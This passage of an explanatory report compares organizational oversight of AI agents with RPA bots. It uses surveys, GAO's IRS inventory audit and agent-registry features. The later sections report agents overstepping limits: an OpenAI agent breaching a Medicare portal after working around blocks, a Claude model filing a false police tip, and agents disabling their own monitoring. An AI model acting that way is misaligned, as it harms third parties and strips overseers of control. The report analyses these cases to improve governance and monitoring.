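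The Token Security result also needs careful reading, because the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that 82 percent of enterprises "have" unknown agents, whereas respondents had reported discovering previously unknown agents during the past year. An organization that searches for unknown agents will discover more of them than one that doesn't, so a discovery is partly a sign of oversight. In the same survey, 68 percent were highly confident that they could see their agents, so at least half of all respondents (68 + 82 − 100) were both highly confident and had discovered an unknown agent. The alliance treats this as a contradiction. Some of the confidence is probably misplaced, but some respondents may have been confident because they had just finished searching.

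Such agents were most common in internal automation or scripting environments, which 51 percent of respondents named. Business units used to build bots in much the same way. But 40 percent named purchased software with automation built in. Unlike bots, agents of that kind don't need anyone at the company to build them.

The Zenity survey covered unsanctioned agents rather than unknown ones. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 54 percent of organizations had between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. That range is wide, and security staff could count only the agents they had heard of.

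Agents that employees write themselves and run on their own laptops may be the hardest to find. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) notes that many proposals for overseeing agents, such as activity logs, assume that the agent runs on systems the organization controls. Some security software can now recognize well-known agents on a laptop. Organizations had similar trouble detecting RPA bots that ran outside the main platform, and research on shadow IT found long ago that organizations underestimate how much they have.

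### What the IRS left off its list

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked an agency's AI inventory itself instead of asking people about theirs. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines the Internal Revenue Service, the agency that made its first bot optional and then missed its savings forecast. The agency's inventory covers every use of AI for a particular business need, including chatbots and models that help select tax returns for audit, so it is much broader than a list of agents.

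The IRS listed 10 uses of AI in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025. Most of the growth came from new uses, since the IRS had started 84 of the 126 in the previous three years, but some came from listing older uses late. The IRS had begun 43 uses before August 2022 that it did not add to its internal inventory until 2023 or later. In November 2022, it began work on a tool for spotting possible insider threats, but did not list the tool until June 2025.

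GAO found at least one problem in 62 entries. More than a quarter of all entries did not state what benefit the IRS expected, and nearly a tenth did not give the project's status or the stage it had reached. At HUD, five of the 14 bots listed as in production weren't in use. The two error rates aren't comparable, because omitting an expected benefit is a smaller error than listing an unused bot as in production.

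The list omitted some tools entirely, including several AI tools from contractors that the Criminal Investigation unit used to gather online information for building cases. Officials responsible for missing tools knew about the agency's AI rules but not that the rules applied to contractors' products. Other officials did not know that ID.me, which verifies taxpayers' identities for the IRS, used AI to do so. Procurement staff had not checked existing contracts for more cases, and a contract may describe a service without mentioning AI. HUD's evaluators, by contrast, found no bots missing from its list.

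The IRS is also a clearer example of lost oversight than GSA, whose weekly log reviews had never taken place. In 2024 the IRS set up an AI governance team and introduced quality reviews of the inventory entries. In early 2025 the team lost more than three quarters of its staff, including contractors, and the IRS suspended the reviews. By May the team was accepting entries that gave little more than a name, a contact and a business unit. Officials reasoned that a partial entry was better than none, which seems right, but such entries can't show whether anybody still needs a tool. Departures elsewhere made it harder for the remaining staff to tell which projects were active, paused or canceled.

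The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations. In February 2026 it published a policy that explains when contractors' AI belongs in the inventory, and it brought back expert reviews for high-impact uses. Other agencies have had trouble with their inventories too. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites an earlier GAO review of 20 agencies, in which only five had comprehensive data on every use of AI.

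### Naming an owner

In the Zenity survey, only 15 percent of respondents said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner. The largest group, 34 percent, said that between 26 and 50 percent did. If this is accurate, most agents in many organizations had no owner from the start, rather than losing one over time. No comparable figure exists for bots, so we can't tell from the survey whether agents are less likely than bots to have an owner.

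*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on the Aembit survey, which asked which team decides how agents log in and what they can reach. The security team decided at 28 percent of organizations, development or engineering at 21 percent, and IT at 19 percent. Another 9 percent named a team that specializes in managing accounts and access, and 9 percent had no clear owner. When asked who is responsible if an agent does something unintended, only 18 percent named a business or product owner. With RPA, the process owner was supposed to approve the bot's rules and confirm its results. A security team can cut off an agent's access, but it is less likely than the process owner to know, for example, that a supplier's corrected invoice replaces the original.

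ISACA put a similar question about AI systems in general to more than 3,400 people who work in IT audit, security, privacy and related fields. Asked who would ultimately be responsible if AI caused serious harm, 28 percent named the board or executives and 20 percent did not know (ISACA, 2026). ISACA sells training in these subjects, but no software company sponsored the poll.

Some software now requires someone to be responsible for each agent. In Microsoft's identity system for agents, every agent identity must have a sponsor, who is accountable for its business purpose and decides whether the organization still needs it. Separate technical owners manage its settings. GSA recommended a similar pair of roles for bots, but the federal identity playbook exempted low-impact bots from needing either. Microsoft's rule is stricter because it has no exemption for minor agents.

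Even when every agent must have an owner, that person can become an owner in name only. Microsoft warns that when a sponsor leaves, nobody tells the manager who inherits their agents unless the company has set up automatic notices. Simform, a software company, noticed that Microsoft's more detailed instructions describe the transfer as happening only if an administrator has set up a task for it. Otherwise, the listed sponsor would still be the person who left.

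Microsoft's *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* (2025) announced a feature that finds agents whose creators have left, so that an administrator can review, block or delete them. Administrators can now also reassign these agents in bulk to the creators' former managers. This is quick, but it makes managers responsible for agents they may never have seen. *Agent 365 bulk reassign orphan agents using agent management rules* (Pentyala, 2026) adds that the reassignment rule covers only agents made with one of Microsoft's tools.

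### Reviewing access and activity

Agents use a wider mix of accounts than bots did. In the Aembit survey, which allowed multiple answers, 52 percent of respondents said their agents used an application's identity, 43 percent a shared service account, 36 percent a dedicated identity and 31 percent a human user's identity. Shared accounts make it hard to tell which agent acted, as they did with bots.

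An agent that borrows a person's identity causes a different problem when other people use it. Suppose a finance manager who can see everyone's salary builds an agent to answer questions about invoices, and the agent runs with the manager's access. A clerk who uses it might then get salary data they could not open directly. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten practitioners and surveyed 370 executives. A governance professional in health care told them of this concern about patients' records. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, but the problem is not new. HUD's inspector general had asked the department to make sure that an attended bot ran with its user's permissions.

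Many organizations don't seem to check agents' credentials closely. In the Aembit survey, 33 percent of respondents did not know how often their organization changed them, and 9 percent said it did so rarely or never. GSA's rules, by comparison, required a password manager to change unattended bots' passwords frequently. Three quarters of the survey's respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, though most of them only "somewhat".

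The share of organizations that can reconstruct what an agent did depends heavily on the wording of the question:

- In the Strata survey, 28 percent could reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system across all environments.
- Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reported that 49 percent could audit every agent action.
- In the Aembit survey, 69 percent agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to the context or initiator, but only 25 percent agreed strongly.

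The Aembit survey is also the source of a widely repeated figure, that 68 percent of organizations cannot clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. That figure includes everyone who did not say they could tell the two apart "very clearly", so an organization that could usually tell the difference would count as one that couldn't. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) repeats the figure without this qualification.

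Being able to trace an agent's actions is of little use unless somebody checks them. In ISACA's poll, 36 percent said that people approve most AI actions beforehand, and 26 percent that people review selected decisions or patterns afterwards. Another 11 percent said people step in only after an alert, and 20 percent did not know. In the Token Security survey, 68 percent said they review agents' permissions, as Greenberg reported for the news site Digit. That figure may include organizations whose reviews exist only in written policy, though if the reviews do take place, the record would be much better than GSA's with its bots. Before the audit, somebody at GSA who had read its policy could have told a survey that the agency reviewed every bot each year.

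### Retiring agents

Retirement was the weakest part of the plan for bots, and it seems to be weak for agents too. In the Token Security survey, 21 percent of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents, and 19 percent were highly confident that they retired them fully. Far more, 59 percent, said they clearly documented an agent's purpose at the start of its life. GSA's rules for bots were also weaker on retirement than on the start of a bot's life.

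*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes a remedy that GSA lacked. Companies would create and remove agents' accounts with the same standard software protocol they use when employees join or leave, and then verify that the access is gone. This would help with accounts that remain after their agents are retired, but it would not by itself remove the access that people received because they ran or built an agent, which GSA overlooked when it retired 24 bots.

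An organization may also need to stop an agent in an emergency. In the Aembit survey, 64 percent of respondents were at least moderately confident that they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's access, and only 7 percent had no clear way to do it. But in ISACA's survey, which again covers all AI systems, 56 percent did not know how quickly their organization could halt one after a security incident. According to ISACA's *The AI security gap*, only 12 percent had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI, and an untested process may fail when somebody needs it. Many respondents were auditors or privacy specialists, who might not have known the answers even if their colleagues in IT did.

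### Registries and centers of excellence

Almost everyone Elsayed and Jones interviewed thought governance has to start with a registry showing which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. The COSO guidance asked for much the same information about unattended bots. Software can now collect some of it automatically. Microsoft's registry lists the agents connected to its Copilot assistant, whether they come from Microsoft, another company or the organization's own employees.

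A registry can also control which agents people may use. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) proposes a design in which a new agent enters the registry as a draft that lists its owner, its AI model and the tools it can use. Software tests the agent and compares its scores with set limits. Colleagues can't find the agent in the registry until it has passed and been approved, and if its scores later fall too far, an alarm triggers its demotion. The ICT company's central hub did a similar job for bots by hand, and its delays suggest that automatic tests could shorten the wait a lot.

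Besides testing and listing bots, the staff of a good center of excellence asked whether a process was worth automating, whether a bot already existed for it and whether the process owner agreed with the rules. Software can require somebody to enter an owner's name, but it can't check whether the owner understands the work.

In the Strata survey, 58 percent of respondents estimated that they had between 1 and 100 agents. With that many, somebody can still call every owner once a year and ask whether the agent is useful, which is how HUD's evaluators found most of the errors in its list. Some companies already have thousands of agents, according to Elsayed and Jones, and Microsoft may be right in arguing that companies will have thousands or even millions, too many for people to oversee individually.

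A single registry also rarely covers every agent. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) reports that 5 percent of organizations in the Zenity survey used one agent platform, while 43 percent used four or more. Organizations therefore have to combine several registries and look for agents missing from all of them, just as companies had to compare RPA platform records with accounts and invoices.

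A platform owner can force a cleanup that a center of excellence would have struggled to impose. Under Microsoft's *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026), customers had from May 1 to June 15 to re-register their agents through a new system, after which any they missed would stop working. This resembles a scream test with a warning. It could expose agents nobody needs, unless administrators re-registered all of them, but it could also stop a useful agent whose owner had left.

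### Where agents started with more oversight

When the White House promoted robotic process automation in 2018, it asked US federal agencies to report the hours they saved but did not ask them to count their bots. Agencies have had to publish inventories of their AI since a December 2020 executive order, and Congress later put the requirement into law. The IRS's AI inventory had serious gaps, but because the law required one, the Government Accountability Office could check it and identify what was missing.

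IT and security staff also appear to have become involved earlier with AI agents than with RPA. In the Aembit survey, security, engineering, IT or access specialists managed agents' access at 77 percent of organizations, whereas many early RPA programs began in business units that kept IT at a distance. The survey probably exaggerates the contrast, because all its respondents worked in IT or security and may not know about agents that other departments run. According to EntraDiff, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, administrators can also let any employee create the template for an agent's identity in Microsoft's system.

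ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) found that 38 percent of organizations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28 percent a year earlier. This is progress, but a policy alone may not keep oversight in place, since HUD and GSA also had policies for their software robots.

### Forrester's forecast

In June 2024 Forrester analyst Bernhard Schaffrik predicted that agents would repeat the problems of large RPA programs. His *Automation Builders, Beware! Don’t Repeat The RPA Mistakes With Agentic Automation* warned of an unmanageable number of agents with overlapping functions, poor governance and high running and maintenance costs. Schaffrik did not oppose agents, but he advised companies to check first whether a bot, a direct connection between systems or a better process would solve the problem.

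The prediction of overlap fits what GAO found at the IRS, though this evidence, too, is about AI in general rather than agents specifically. The IRS's inventory contained at least six tools for extracting data from paper tax forms, from different vendors and in five business units. Two units had separate tools for finding audit issues on the same form, and officials behind one of them said they might not have built it if they had known about the other. Several bodies had overseen individual uses of AI, but none was responsible for the agency's AI investments as a whole. In March 2025 the IRS also suspended its central reviews, which had not compared new projects with the inventory.

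Schaffrik's prediction of poor governance was partly right. In November 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, more than half of whom said their AI could act on its own. The 87 percent figure shows widespread dissatisfaction, but this could be because respondents had no controls or because they had started using some and found gaps.

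The prediction about costs is harder to check. The two IRS units most involved with AI spent an estimated $58 million on it in fiscal year 2024, but the estimate left out ongoing maintenance and some staff costs.

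## Where AI agents differ from bots

Schaffrik expected agents to repeat the problems of RPA, and many organizations do find agents hard to list and retire. But unlike a bot, an agent chooses its own steps, takes instructions in ordinary language, can start and direct other agents, and can sometimes change the systems that monitor it. These abilities make some of the old ways of losing oversight more likely and others less likely. They also give organizations new ways to track their automations.

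### When a supplier's portal changes

Suppose one supplier stops emailing its invoices and posts them on a web portal instead. Every night the invoice bot logs in, opens a page called "Invoices" and downloads whatever is new. Then the supplier redesigns the portal. The page is now called "Billing", and it also lists provisional invoices, which the supplier may still correct.

The bot can't find the old page, so it stops. The next morning the accounts payable team notices that nothing has arrived from this supplier and calls a developer. The developer finds the new page, sees the provisional invoices and asks the process owner what to do with them. The repair takes a day, but afterwards two people know about the change and the bot has a rule for provisional invoices.

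An AI agent would probably finish the job that night. It would look for another page with invoices, find "Billing" and download the new ones. If it recognized that the company shouldn't pay provisional invoices yet, it would do better than the bot and save a day's repair. If it didn't recognize this, it would enter them with the rest, and the team would see a normal number of new invoices in the morning. Either way, nobody would learn that the portal had changed unless the agent reported it or somebody read its log.

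The agent might also do the task in a way that nobody would have approved. If the new portal rejected the company's login, the agent might use a password that an employee had saved for another purpose, and the invoices would still arrive on time.

A bot can keep running after a change only if the new situation still fits its script. Agents can adapt to far more changes, so many problems that would have stopped a bot may go unnoticed.

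With fewer breakdowns, staff would spend less time on repairs and have more time for review. But bot breakdowns also gave employees practice at doing the work by hand and sometimes revealed that a bot's owner had left. If an agent rarely stops, a company could take much longer to discover that nobody is responsible for it or, as at AccComp, that hardly anyone remembers how to do the work.

### An agent that did not stop

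Something similar to the portal example happened in June 2026. A research team at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent was repeatedly blocked and tried other ways to get the information, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). One of these led it into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, where it read files that were not public and wrote to the server. At the time of the press conference, the government had found no sign that the agent reached personal information. A bot would most likely have stopped at the first block.

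Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline using documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The breach took place early on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On September 10, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed the responsible agency's address for public tip-offs, and staff noticed the message about 36 hours later. Better monitoring could have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI documented the breach, but not the four weeks OpenAI then took to tell the Australian government.

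Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has seen similar behavior. It uses the term "persistence" for cases in which a model can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models getting around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact".

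### Rules that no longer describe the work

Anyone who reads a bot's up-to-date design document knows what the bot will do. An agent's instructions state a goal and some limits, and the agent works out the rest. Vu and colleagues also point out that the underlying AI models involve chance, so an agent that passes a test once may act differently the next time.

The difference matters most where the instructions have a gap. In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions" (company report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic*, 2026). One of the pages was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. The model filled it in, writing that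 it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

Anthropic found the false tip in its test logs on September 28, ten weeks later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. They then found it among the spam in their records, so it had never reached an investigator. Claude agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department form, according to Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026). The department processed none of them.

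Practitioners told Vu and colleagues that they would restrict agents in high-risk areas such as changing systems or communicating with outsiders. A ban on submitting forms without approval could have prevented the tip, but much office work consists of submitting forms, so an agent under that ban would need somebody's approval all day. With a bot, the builder and the process owner settle most questions about approval once, before launch.

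Serious departures from instructions appear to be rare. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's own safety assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model circumvented a restriction in less than 0.01 percent of individual responses. Even so, if an agent needed 20 responses to process an invoice and circumvented a restriction in 0.01 percent of them, about one invoice in 500 would be affected. At 400 invoices a night, that is about four cases in a working week. Someone who checked 20 invoices a month would find one roughly every two years. The real rate is lower than the one used here, and many of the cases may be harmless, but sampling by hand is a poor way to find them.

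### Agents that anyone can make

Office staff usually needed some training before they could build a bot, but an employee may only have to type "every morning, check the supplier's portal and tell me what's new" to make a simple agent. One practitioner told Vu and colleagues that this would let more employees start changes themselves and depend less on specialists. Lists of bots became less reliable as more people built bots. Agents make this problem worse, and few organizations can name an owner for nearly all of their existing agents.

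*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic, itself an AI developer, was building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than the company intended.

In other ways, agents are easier to oversee than bots. Their instructions are in ordinary language, so a manager who inherits an agent can read them in a minute and at least find out what it is for, while a bot's script may need a developer to explain it. If employees make their agents on a platform that the company controls, the platform can also list each one automatically, which nobody could do for bots that a sales team ran on a laptop.

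Savings from AI agents may be hard to verify for a different reason than savings from bots. GSA and HUD overstated what their bots saved because they reused the forecasts that had justified building them. Nobody needs a forecast to justify an agent that takes five minutes to make, which removes one source of inflated totals. But the company may then have no record of how long the task used to take, and without one it can't calculate the savings.

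### Agents that direct other agents

One bot can start another, for example by leaving a file in a folder, but only if a builder has set this up in advance. An agent can divide its work among other agents as it goes. To clear a backlog of invoices, it might start one agent to read the mailbox, another to search the portal and a third to enter the results. Some of the practitioners Vu and colleagues interviewed saw agentic AI mainly as a layer that coordinates specialized agents in this way.

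All three helpers might finish within an hour, so a yearly review would never include them. A company could reasonably treat them as part of the agent that started them and hold that agent's owner responsible. Access is harder to manage. If the helpers use the original agent's account, the accounting system's records won't show which of them made a mistake, the same problem that arises when bots share a login. If each helper gets its own account, someone has to make sure all three accounts are closed an hour later.

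Nolan (2026) reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, and that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the agents for weeks, so the problem was not only monitoring but also the failure to inform the public.

### Monitoring that an agent can change

A bot can't interfere with its own log unless somebody programs it to. Oversight of bots usually failed because people neglected it, as at HUD and GSA. Agents may also weaken oversight themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

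A week without alerts could mean that nothing went wrong, or that the alerts no longer work. To tell the difference, a company has to test its monitoring regularly. Separation of duties also helps, so an agent should not have permission to change its own logs, alerts or entry in the register.

### From AI developers to ordinary offices

Nearly all of these incidents happened at companies that develop AI, so they don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary offices. Information Age reported that OpenAI's agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models when it entered the Medicare portal. An accounts department also wouldn't ask an agent to make up tasks on random websites. AI developers run agents on an enormous scale and search the records for misbehavior, so a handful of incidents among billions of runs may reflect a very low rate.

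Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four more serious cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests of their hacking skills. The testers had told the models to attack targets in what they wrongly described as a simulation. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks for a cyberattack. It also found that the model acted alone in each case and never tried to hide what it had done. However, Anthropic was assessing its own product, and its findings concern break-ins. The milder habit of working around restrictions has appeared in Anthropic's internal use of Claude as well as in its tests.

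ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, pointed to a news report about an AI assistant whose user had asked it to book gym classes. The assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't approved this, and the assistant couldn't undo it. A booking bot would have done this only if someone had written those steps into its script.

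*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes Ax Sharma, head of research at the security vendor Manifold Security, on the Medicare breach. He argues that if a leading AI lab can't see its own agent probing another system in real time, other organizations should assume that they can't either, unless they have dedicated monitoring. OpenAI also took a week to notice its agent's attack on the technology firm Hugging Face, according to people familiar with the case cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

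Sharma's employer has an interest in this conclusion, and a company with 50 agents has far fewer records to watch than OpenAI. But such a company also has fewer people to watch them and is less likely to look for misbehavior. If ordinary companies report no incidents, that may be as uninformative as GSA's statement that its bots had caused none.

### Using AI to keep track of automations

Much of the oversight that organizations neglected was tedious work they had too few people to do, and agents can do a lot of it. An agent could compare the RPA platform's records with the list of accounts and the software invoices every night, instead of once during a cleanup. It could also ask each listed owner whether anyone still uses the bot's output, and report those who don't reply. After the IRS suspended its inventory reviews, an agent could have kept asking for the missing details, though someone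 would still have had to act on the answers.

An agent could write the missing documentation too. It could turn a bot's script into a plain description, compare it with the company's current policy, and point out outdated rules. It could also interview the clerk who used to do the work and record why each rule exists. These records would be very useful to a new owner, but they would do less to maintain the team's knowledge, because people would have to read them.

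A company can keep its bots and use agents to repair them. In the portal example, the company would use an agent only when the bot breaks. The agent would find the "Billing" page, propose a change to the script and point out the provisional invoices, and a person would approve the change. This would save much of the repair time and still leave a written rule that matches what the bot does. One practitioner told Vu and colleagues that processes often get stuck on errors in shared records, such as mismatched product codes or prices, and that an agent could find and fix these by itself. Another would not let an agent change the source systems on its own. If the agent only proposes corrections, the company can get most of the benefit while keeping to that limit.

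AI has already reviewed more logs than people could. After the break-ins, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, records of what its models had done. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending two minutes on each would have needed about 150 years of full-time work.

The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is encouraging, but finding four known cases doesn't show how many unknown ones the search would miss. An earlier search by AI agents had missed one of the four. It covered about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Anthropic believed its models could have reached the internet, but it left out another set of tests that also had access. The company found that set only while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside research group. Like human reviewers, AI reviewers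 can't check records that nobody has put on the list.

An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the agent it checks. A model that enters provisional invoices without recognizing that they need different treatment may miss the same mistake when it reviews the log. So it would still be useful for someone who knows the work to check a sample, even if software reads everything.

People can also become the bottleneck when software raises more warnings than they can investigate. Anthropic uses automated review to find faults in its training environments, the tasks on which its models practice. By spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could vet them, because people had to make the final decision on each one the software flagged. In some cases reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use. The company stopped all changes for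 about a month in April and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments and brought them back only once they were fixed. Most companies would be reluctant to freeze their automations for a month, but if they leave nobody time to deal with the warnings, automated review could become another control that exists in policy but not in practice.

Monitoring software can also stop an agent before anyone reads a log. Anthropic has built a monitor for its own tests that ends the task and alerts a person if a model tries to exceed its limits. A company could similarly require the invoice agent to stop and notify accounts payable whenever the portal rejected its login or showed a type of invoice it had not processed before. The team would then learn about the change, as it did when the bot broke. The agent would sometimes stop when it could have solved the problem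 harmlessly, so the process owner would have to decide which changes are worth the interruption.
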